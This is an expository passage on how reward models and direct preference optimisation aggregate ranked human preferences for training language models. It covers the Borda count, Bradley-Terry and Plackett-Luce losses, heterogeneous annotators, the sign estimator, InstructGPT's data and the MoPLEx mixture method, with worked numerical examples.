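Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example in which the Borda count contradicts a majority preference. In terms of rankings, 60 percent of people answer A, B, C, 30 percent answer B, C, A, and 10 percent answer C, B, A. A beats both B and C by 60 percent to 40. But everyone ranks B first or second, and B has the highest Borda count, at 1.3, compared with 1.2 for A and 0.5 for C. The fitted utilities are 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that B beats A in 54 percent of comparisons, although only 40 percent of people prefer B to A.

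The two-order population helps explain why pairs lead to the Borda count rather than some other scoring of places. In a second population, half the people answer B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. All the pairs again split evenly, but now A is everyone's second choice. A rule that scores second place above the midpoint between first and last would favour B in the first population and A in the second, so an analyst could not calculate its result from the pairs alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues use almost the same example to prove that the Borda count is the only place-scoring rule that an analyst can calculate this way. Some rules that do not score places, such as counting how many rivals an option beats by a majority, can also be calculated from pairs.

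The same problem arises when people judge by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel part of the data so that the question did not reveal which criterion had been used. They tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 percent of pairs, compared with 3.7 percent for one trained only on harmlessness.

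To fix this, they estimate a distribution of utilities for each answer and score the answer by the low end of that distribution. An answer that does well on one criterion and badly on the other then gets a low score. The best version scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4 percent of pairs, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary pooled model. The improvement on harmful answers came from using the low end, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1 percent of pairs when it used average utility.

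### What pairwise data recover

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data without assuming that utilities exist. For each pair of options, the data contain the share of answers that favour each one. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these shares only if we can assign each option a single positive number so that the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two options' numbers.

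For three options, this means that the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. In the population with a 60 percent majority for A, the first two odds are 1.5 and 9, so their product is 13.5, but the actual odds of A over C are 1.5. No set of utilities can match all three odds. The two-order population passes this test because all its odds are 1, so passing it does not show that people agree.

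Pukdee and colleagues also show that a dataset always passes the test if each comparison pairs a winner drawn from one pool with a loser drawn independently from another. An answer that makes up 6 percent of the winners and 2 percent of the losers then gets a utility of ln(6/2), or about 1.10. A developer might build such a dataset by having one language model write good answers and another write bad ones. The fitted utilities would describe the difference between the two pools, whether or not anyone had a preference of that strength.

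When no utilities match the data, fitting the model gives the closest match. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the choice of pairs can change the result. If the survey in the 60 percent example never asks people to compare A with C, the model can match the other two pairs exactly, and it puts A ahead of B by 0.41. If all three pairs are equally common, it puts B ahead of A by 0.15.

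Collecting more answers reduces sampling error but does not remove this dependence. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the number of comparisons an analyst needs depends on how clear the preferences are within pairs and how well the pairs connect the options.

### When the majority and the average disagree

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B by a utility of 1, and 30 percent prefer B to A by 4. The average utility gap favours B:

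0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

If everyone answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, people in the first group choose A 73.1 percent of the time and those in the second choose it 1.8 percent of the time. Overall, A wins

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7 percent

of comparisons. The pooled model therefore puts A ahead by 0.07, while the average puts B ahead by 0.5.

Making the minority care more hardly changes how often A wins. If they preferred B by 40 instead of 4, the average would favour B by 11.3, but A would still win 51.2 percent of comparisons. People who prefer B by 4 already choose it 98 percent of the time, so a stronger preference can barely raise that rate.

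Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where this would matter. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for students from low-income families. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which makes its answers slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

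*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains the distortion as a weighting of people. It studies a model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If the differences in features between answers follow a normal distribution, the pooled estimate points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who choose less predictably count for more. In the example with A and B, the variance is 0.197 for someone in the majority, about 11 times the 0.018 for someone in the minority. The 2026 conference version describes the effect as giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

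A better fitting method cannot always fix this, because anonymous comparisons may not be enough to determine average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In the first, half the people prefer B to A by 3 units of utility and half prefer A to B by 1. In the second, half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3. If everyone chooses the option they prefer, both populations split 50 to 50, but average utility is higher for B in the first and for A in the second.

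Repeated answers from the same people can recover the average, as described earlier, but they are scarce. Aiyer and Shao mention an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses. It had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user.

### Training one model for several types of people

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when one language model has to serve several types of users, the developer's only workable goal, under mild conditions, is a weighted sum of the types' utilities. They consider equal weight for each user the natural choice.

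Their argument depends on utility having no fixed zero. Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for A and 0 for B, and Ben's are 0 for A and 2 for B. A developer might want to choose the option whose worst-off user does best. Adding 5 to both of Ben's utilities changes none of his choices, but the worst-off user then has 1 under A and 0 under B, so A wins. If we add 5 to Ann's utilities instead, the worst-off user has 0 under A and 2 under B, so B wins. We cannot tell from the data which version is right. If the developer instead compares the sum of the users' utilities, the added constant raises the totals for A and B equally, so B wins either way.

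Existing methods do not reach this goal. Shirali and colleagues find that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count. Here an answer's Borda count is its chance of beating another answer drawn from the training data, so it depends on which answers the developer collected.

In one example, half the people give three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them utilities of 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility, at 5. When the third answer makes up 2 percent of the data and the other two are equally common, the method ranks the second answer above the first. When the third answer's share rises to 4 percent, the method ranks the first above the second, although nobody's preferences have changed.

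The method can also favour an answer that few people want, much as the Plackett-Luce model favoured B. Suppose one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The first two groups give their favourite length a utility of 4, all three groups give medium a utility of 1, and all other utilities are 0. The average utility is then 1.33 for long summaries, 1.33 for short ones and 1 for medium ones. But medium wins 50.3 percent of comparisons against each of the others, so the method ranks it first.

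Shirali and colleagues found a similar result in a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They used the answers to estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third of the four responses had the highest Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice. The average was highest for "not at all likely". Changing how often each response appeared in comparisons also changed which one had the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues selected this question for reanalysis, and nobody in the survey compared the responses. The researchers also report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys, but this example does not show how common such discrepancies are.

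Some information about the annotators helps a developer account for disagreement. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same person, the developer can partly correct the training method. If every type of user judges every comparison, one method reaches the best model given enough data, but it learns only from the comparisons on which all the types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method with this guarantee can use the remaining comparisons. To use all the data, a developer has to fit a separate reward model for each type and average them, which takes more computation and storage.

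### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a simpler change for developers who have only anonymous comparisons. The usual method fits a utility function to predict choice probabilities. Their sign estimator fits it to predict only which option wins, so it aims to match the majority's choice in each pair.

Fitting a single set of utilities to everyone's rankings recovers the order of the average utilities if people's tastes are symmetric around the average. That is, for every group whose utilities are above the average by some amount, an equally large group is below it by the same amount. These deviations cancel, so the option with the higher average utility also wins the majority of comparisons. The mixed logit with normally distributed tastes meets this condition.

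The example with 70 and 30 percent does not meet that condition. The average gap is −0.5, with 70 percent of people 1.5 above it and 30 percent 3.5 below it. A wins 51.7 percent of comparisons, so the sign estimator also picks A, although B has the higher average utility. The sign estimator does better in the example where B led on the Borda count. A wins a majority against both B and C, so the estimator puts A first. A also has by far the highest average in the utilities Siththaranjan and colleagues use for that example, 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C.

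The method's weaker assumptions make its estimates less precise. In theory, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons. The number of correct predictions is also hard to optimise, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training.

The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini received summaries of real people's answers to about 500 survey questions and estimated how each person would choose between pairs of chatbot answers. The angle between the estimated utilities and the true average, which is 0° when their directions match perfectly, fell from 63° with the usual method to 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from about 12 or 13 percent to 8 percent. A mixture model with two groups did better than the usual method but worse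 than the sign estimator, and mixtures with three or five groups did worse than the one with two.

These simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method can work when its main assumption fails. But an angle of 41° is still a large error, and the experiment included no choices made by real people. The "true" utilities came from a language model's guesses about people.

### The case for a single utility

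The criticism of the Borda count assumes that average utility is the right goal. Aouad and colleagues defend that goal with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but averaging requires utilities that can be compared between people. Choices do not provide such utilities, since one person's fitted utility may be larger only because they answered more consistently.

This may be true of the minority in the example where A won 51.7 percent of comparisons. If they care as much as the majority but answer four times as consistently, averaging gives each of them four times the influence of a person in the majority, and B wins only because its supporters paid more attention. The 70 percent majority for A would then be a good reason to choose A.

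The Borda count avoids this problem because each person distributes the same number of points, so nobody gains influence by caring more or answering more consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving less weight to extreme utilities can be an advantage, since serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count also never puts an option first if it would lose a majority vote against each of the others. Such an option wins fewer than half of its comparisons, so at least one other option must have a higher count.

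Its main weakness is that the result depends on which options are listed. In the example where B had a count of 1.3 and A had 1.2, removing C would make A the winner, because 60 percent of people prefer A to B. People can also change the result by misreporting their rankings. If more than a sixth of those who rank A, B, C answered A, C, B instead, B's count would fall below 1.2 and A, their favourite, would win. This risk is greater than in an ordinary survey when annotators know how a developer will use their answers and want to influence the result.

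When disagreement is small, the choice between the Borda count and the average often makes little difference. Suppose we divide the gaps in the example by ten, so that 70 percent of people prefer A by 0.1 and 30 percent prefer B by 0.4. The average now favours B by 0.05. A wins 48.8 percent of comparisons, so the fitted gap favours B by 0.0485, almost the same as the average. For small gaps, the probability of choosing an option rises nearly in a straight line with its utility, so averaging the probabilities is nearly the same as averaging the utilities.

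Larger disagreements can also be harmless if they affect all options alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order matches the order of the averages when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, with mild restrictions on its shape. The gaming data probably do not meet this condition, because opinions seem to vary more about the PC than about the Xbox.

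An analyst can see the effect by comparing the results of different questions. Based on top choices, the PC's worth is 2.2 times the Xbox's, but their Borda counts and average ranks are nearly equal. A shop that expects each student to buy one platform should look at the top choices. The Borda count is more useful for choosing a single platform for a shared common room.

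## Training AI systems on ranked answers

Every student in the gaming survey ranked the same six platforms, so a table of six utilities could summarise the results. A language model writes new text for each request, and most of its answers appear in only one person's ranking. A table with a separate utility for each answer would not work here, because it would have no entry for answers written later, and an answer ranked first in its only ranking has never lost a comparison, so its estimated utility would be infinite.

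Developers therefore replace the table with a neural network, the reward model. It takes a prompt x and an answer y as input and returns one number, u(x, y), which serves as the systematic utility. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. An annotator ranks them.
3. The developer adjusts the reward model until answers that ranked higher tend to get higher scores.
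4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on a ranking of answers to one question also changes the scores of answers to other questions. But a large network can memorise the rankings in its training data and then predict new ones badly.

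### The rankings behind InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this procedure to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. The data for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts.

The researchers cut each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model by minimising, for each prompt, the average over its pairs of

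−ln σ(u(x, winner) − u(x, loser))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so one pass updated the network on the same text eight times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch, so that the network scored each answer once and the whole ranking produced a single update. This took much less computation and made predictions on new data more accurate.

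Averaging over the pairs also gives every prompt the same weight. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prompts with more answers would otherwise dominate the training.

A reward model's scores, like utilities, have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. To test whether a reward model could predict the choices of people it was not trained on, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices in the group left out, compared with 72.4 percent in the groups used for training. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test, so the small drop does not show how well the models would predict the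 preferences of users in general.

### Who ranks the answers now

Since then, AI systems have taken over much of the ranking. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which language models, or vision-language models that also process images, supplied the preferences. Researchers also often build rankings from ratings. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt on several criteria, and sorting the answers by rating gives one ranking for each criterion.

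*Tuna* (2023) used GPT-4 to rank four answers directly and compared GPT-4's rankings with those of human annotators on 50 questions. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.72. Swapping two adjacent answers in a list of four gives 0.8, so on average the two rankings differed by slightly more than one such swap.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) argue in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* that pairwise comparisons became popular partly because people struggle to rank options that differ only slightly. A vision-language model can rank several images in one request without fatigue. Long rankings are therefore easy to collect, but their lower places may still be inaccurate.

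### What cutting a ranking into pairs costs

The 15 pairwise comparisons in a ranking of six answers are not independent. If the answers are equally good and each one's comparisons with the other five were independent coin tosses, its number of wins would have a variance of 5 × 1/4 = 1.25. In a ranking, each answer is equally likely to take any of the six places, and so to have 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 wins, which gives a variance of 35/12 ≈ 2.92.

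The Bradley-Terry utilities depend only on these wins. Their variance is therefore 2.92/1.25 = 2.33 times what a program would report if it treated the pairs as independent, so its standard errors would be too small by a factor of √2.33 = 1.53.

We can also compare the pairs with the Plackett-Luce loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole ranking. On the scale used earlier to compare question formats, a full ranking of six carries 3.55 units of information under the Plackett-Luce model. Each pair carries 1/2, so 15 independent pairs would carry 7.5. Dividing by 2.33 leaves 3.21 for 15 pairs from one ranking. The pairs keep 3.21/3.55 of the information, or 91 percent, so they lose about 9 percent of the efficiency. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

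| Answers ranked | Pairs | Standard errors too small by a factor of | Efficiency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.15 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.29 | 6% |
| 6 | 15 | 1.53 | 9% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.83 | 12% |

A developer could make up for the small loss of efficiency by collecting about 10 percent more rankings of six answers. The standard errors are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether one answer is really better than another, but a developer can correct them by grouping the pairs by ranking in the calculation.

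Another drawback of InstructGPT's average over pairs is that it gives a ranking of nine answers the same weight as a ranking of four, although by this calculation the longer one carries about three times as much information.

Using only some of the pairs can do more damage. Suppose options A, B and C have worths of 6, 3 and 1, so A should beat B by 2 to 1. If the developer keeps only the pair formed by the first and last options in each ranking, A beats B by 3.5 to 1 in the comparisons that remain. Keeping only pairs of adjacent options gives odds of 1.8 to 1. Using all the pairs gives the correct odds.

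In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed, according to Katkuri and colleagues, that a reward model can learn directly from Plackett-Luce rankings, and that using the whole ranking is statistically more efficient than splitting it into independent pairs. The calculation for equally good answers gives an idea of the size of this advantage.

Later theory does not settle which loss is better in practice. Katkuri and colleagues cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who prove that longer rankings can reduce the data needed if the developer chooses informative options to compare. But Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting the rankings into pairs was faster to compute and performed better in their experiments.

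Xu and Kankanhalli studied a different weakness of the Bradley-Terry model, its sensitivity to small changes in strong preferences. Suppose answers A and C each beat answer B 99 percent of the time. The model then implies that A and C are evenly matched. If A's rate rises to 99.9 percent, the model predicts that A beats C 91 percent of the time. Katkuri and colleagues report that Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the Plackett-Luce model for longer rankings is less sensitive to such changes, though still fragile.

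These results assume that everyone shares the same utilities. When people disagree, the choice of loss can change which answer scores highest. Training on pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, while the Plackett-Luce loss can favour a compromise answer.

### Training on rankings without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. It starts from the goal in step 4 of the procedure, which is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a setting β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' answer probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the known solution. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, the best trained model gives it with probability

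π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the utility gives

u(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare answers, as a student's age did in the gaming model. The worth of an answer is then (π/π₀)^β, up to a common factor. The Plackett-Luce formula converts these worths into the probability of a whole ranking, and the developer adjusts the language model itself to make the observed rankings more likely. With two answers, this is the usual pairwise method.

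The setting β determines how far preferences move the model. Suppose the original model gives A and B with equal probability, and annotators prefer A by 2 to 1. With β = 1, the trained model should give A twice as often as B. With β = 0.1, it should give A 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often.

This method saves the work of fitting a reward model, but without one, the developer cannot score new answers that the language model writes during training. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that direct methods need data covering the whole range of answers the model might give, while training on new answers scored by a reward model needs data only on the kinds of answers the best model would give.

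### Tests of the two losses

Katkuri and colleagues compared the losses in August 2026 by training a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, took the place of human raters and ranked sets of three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing the task. The researchers fitted one reward model to rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss, a second to the same kind of rankings split into pairs, and a third to single pairs of images only. Each method used four requests per round over 182 rounds, and they repeated every run with five random starting points.

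The table gives the percentage of test attempts in which the robot succeeded.

| Images per request | Loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| 3 | Cut into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| 4 | Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| 4 | Cut into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| 5 | Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| 5 | Cut into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| 2 | Single pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |

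Across all nine combinations of task and length, the success rate averaged 52 percent with Plackett-Luce and 54 percent with pairs. The largest gap, 26 against 7 percent for the button with five images, had a p-value of 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for the nine comparisons.

Katkuri and colleagues conclude that Plackett-Luce is competitive because, in each task, at least one ranking length roughly matched or beat the other methods. That comparison favours Plackett-Luce, since it uses the best of three lengths, chosen after the results were known. For three to five images, theory predicts an efficiency gain of 4 to 8 percent. The study was too small to detect this, as many of its success rates have standard errors of 10 to 20 percentage points.

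More surprisingly, longer rankings did not help. Four rankings of five images contain 40 pairs, ten times as many as four single pairs, yet single pairs had an average success rate of 55 percent. The quality of the rankings may have mattered more than their length. An oracle baseline that did not depend on the vision-language model reached 100 percent for the door and 88 percent for the button.

In August 2026, Li and colleagues tested the losses on language, using rankings of four answers from UltraFeedback. The test was part of their work on MoPLEx, a method for finding groups with different preferences. MoPLEx put 75.0 percent of pairs in the right order with the Plackett-Luce loss, compared with 71.6 percent when they split the rankings into pairs. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of almost three points, so the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard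 error.

### Why three answers reveal more than two

Both losses fit a single utility unless the developer allows for groups. Chidambaram and colleagues ask what kind of data would reveal hidden types of annotators. They assume that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as relevance and style:

u(x, y) = b · ψ(x, y)

Here ψ is the list of features and b is the annotator's weights. The goal is to find the distribution of b across an unlimited population of annotators who each answer only once.

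Comparisons between pairs of answers are not enough to identify how weights differ between annotators. For example, if half the annotators have weights b and the other half have −b, the two halves have opposite preferences of equal strength for any pair, so each answer wins half the time. The results would be the same if every annotator had weights of zero.

For choices among three answers, they rely on a theorem by Fox and colleagues from 2012. It shows that such choices identify the distribution of b, under mild conditions and if the features vary enough between sets of answers. A short calculation shows why the third answer matters. Suppose one answer has a utility of z and the others have a utility of zero. For small z, the probability of choosing it is

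- 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + … if there is one other answer
- 1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27 + … if there are two.

Averaged over people, rankings of three answers depend on the average of z², which measures how widely tastes vary. Comparisons of two answers give no information about that average because they involve only odd powers of z.

For example, suppose half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones. A long, a medium and a short answer have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for the first half, and the reverse for the second. The annotators split 50 to 50 on every pair. But when they choose from all three, the long and short answers each get 44 percent of the choices and the medium answer gets 12 percent. If everyone were indifferent, each answer would get a third.

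This result is consistent with the earlier example of two different mixtures that give identical rankings of three options, because everyone in that example ranked the same three options, while the features here vary from prompt to prompt. The theorem also requires the noise to have the logit form and the list of features to be correct.

Raheja and Pochhi credit the result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is the one by Chidambaram and colleagues.

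Chidambaram and colleagues find the types by combining direct preference optimisation with expectation-maximisation (EM), the method described earlier for mixtures. Each type has its own copy of the language model instead of a table of worths. For each copy, the method multiplies the probabilities that the copy assigns to all of an annotator's choices. It uses these products to work out how likely the annotator is to belong to each type. It then trains each copy by direct preference optimisation, weighting each annotator by the probability that they belong to that copy's type.

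Several answers from the same annotator indicate the annotator's type much more reliably than one. Suppose two types are equally common, and the copy for the first type gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7, while the copy for the second gives each 0.4. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 64 percent after one choice and 94 percent after five.

Chidambaram and colleagues found in experiments that choices among three answers worked better than pairs. Li and colleagues support this with artificial data. Each answer was a list of numbers, and each group of annotators ranked the answers by a different number in the list. When there were three or four groups, a small language model that learned only from pairs assigned annotators to groups hardly better than at random, even after 100,000 comparisons, but it could recover the groups from longer rankings.

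### How MoPLEx looks for groups

Longer rankings can reveal more groups, but annotators may have ranked only two or four answers. MoPLEx is meant to overcome this limit by lengthening the rankings in three steps after the annotators have finished.

First, the original language model writes extra answers to each prompt, and the method places them all below the answers that the annotator ranked, with no order among them. If an annotator preferred A to B, and the model adds C and D, the ranking becomes A, then B, then C and D together. Its probability under the Plackett-Luce model is

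w(A)/(w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(B)/(w(B) + w(C) + w(D))

Li and colleagues checked the assumption with ranking models trained on UltraFeedback. More than 81 percent of the extra answers scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two places.

Second, the method saves computation by scoring only a few answers exactly. For these, it also computes the gradient, which shows how the score would change if the numerical representation of the text changed slightly. It then estimates the score of every other answer:

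estimated score = exact score + gradient · (difference between the two representations)

It repeats this from each exactly scored answer and averages the results.

Li and colleagues describe the error of this approximation as below 5 percent, but their figures are averages of the squared relative error. For the answers furthest from those scored exactly, an average of 4 to 5 percent corresponds to a typical error of 20 to 22 percent. This error seems to do little harm, since scoring every answer exactly raised ranking accuracy only from 75.0 to 75.6 percent. The approximation cut computing time and memory by up to a factor of three.

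MoPLEx fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models with expectation-maximization. Each group in the mixture has its own small set of extra parameters, added to a shared language model.

Li and colleagues prove that lengthening the rankings makes the groups identifiable, but their proof uses rankings in which the extra answers come first or second. MoPLEx always puts the extra answers last, so the proof does not cover its data. The extra answers also carry no new judgments by the annotators, so they seem unlikely to reveal differences that the original rankings did not. Ranking accuracy still fell from 75.0 to 70.7 percent without them. They may help for another reason, such as making it harder for the network to memorise the data.

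### Are the groups real people?

According to the abstract of the MoPLEx paper, the method improves clustering accuracy by 43.7 percent and ranking accuracy by 15.2 percent on average, compared with single ranking models and mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. The detailed results show that these figures are percentage-point differences from the best of the other methods.

| | UltraFeedback | Persona |
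|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 | 12 |
| Clustering accuracy, random guessing | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| Clustering accuracy, best other method | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Clustering accuracy, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Ranking accuracy, best other method | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Ranking accuracy, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The 43.7-point gain in clustering is for UltraFeedback alone, and the average over both datasets is 40.6 points. The 15.2 points for ranking are also an average over both datasets.

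Neither dataset contains groups of real people. The four groups in UltraFeedback are the criteria of helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Li and colleagues used only the cases in which these criteria led to different rankings, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. In the Persona dataset, a language model made the choices while playing invented people, and Li and colleagues selected 12 of these profiles that differ in age, sex and race.

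Preferences alone also cannot explain the clustering result for Persona. Each ranking in this dataset is a single comparison with only two possible outcomes. If the 12 profiles were equally common and judged the same kinds of answers, even a perfect method could identify the right profile at most 2 times in 12, or 17 percent of the time. MoPLEx identified it 57 percent of the time. Either a few profiles were much more common than the rest, or the prompts and answers contained clues about the profile.

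Data with known groups is useful because it lets researchers check a method's assignments. But the researchers also gave MoPLEx the number of groups. Real annotators have no group labels, and their tastes may vary gradually instead of falling into groups. A fairer test would fit the groups to some of each annotator's rankings and check whether the groups predict the rest better than a single utility does.

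### Using several fitted utilities

A developer who has found groups with different utilities can give each group its own model. The developer must then match each new user to a group, for example by asking the user to compare a few sets of answers and applying the same calculation that gave 94 percent after five choices. Separate models avoid trading one group's preferences against another's, but the developer has to store and test all of them. They also make sense only if the disagreement is stable, which Saravanan and colleagues recommend confirming with repeated answers before serving people separately.

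If everyone has to use the same model, the developer needs a rule for combining the utilities. Suppose 80 percent of users belong to one group and 20 percent to another, and the model must give one of three answers. A group's regret is the utility it loses when the model gives that answer instead of the group's favourite.

| Answer | Utility, 80% group | Utility, 20% group | Average utility | Lower of the two utilities | Larger regret |
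|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 |

A has the higher average. B wins under a rule that protects the worst-off group, but that result depends on the arbitrary zero of each utility scale, as in the example of Ann and Ben.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret, which also leads to B here. Adding a constant to a group's utilities shifts the utility of its favourite answer and of every other answer equally, so the regrets stay the same. Their algorithm starts with equal weights for the groups and trains a single language model on everyone's choices. It then measures each group's regret, raises the weights of the groups with the most regret, and trains again.

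This rule has two weaknesses. First, it gives a group of 1 percent as much influence as one of 99 percent. If EM has mistaken a few careless annotators for a group, satisfying them may make the final model much worse for everyone else. Second, regret still depends on the unit of utility, which comes from the noise in people's answers. If the larger group answered five times as consistently, its fitted utilities would be 15, 10 and 0. The larger of the two groups' regrets would then be 4 for A and 5 for B, so the rule would choose A.

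A weighted average has the same problem with units, but the developer can state the weights in advance and set them to the groups' shares. Shirali and colleagues favour this approach, with equal weight for each user. Under the regret rule, the weights are determined during training by which group is hardest to satisfy. A developer who uses either rule should report how each group fares under the final model, because users in the 20 percent group otherwise could not tell that averaging had led to the answer they like least.
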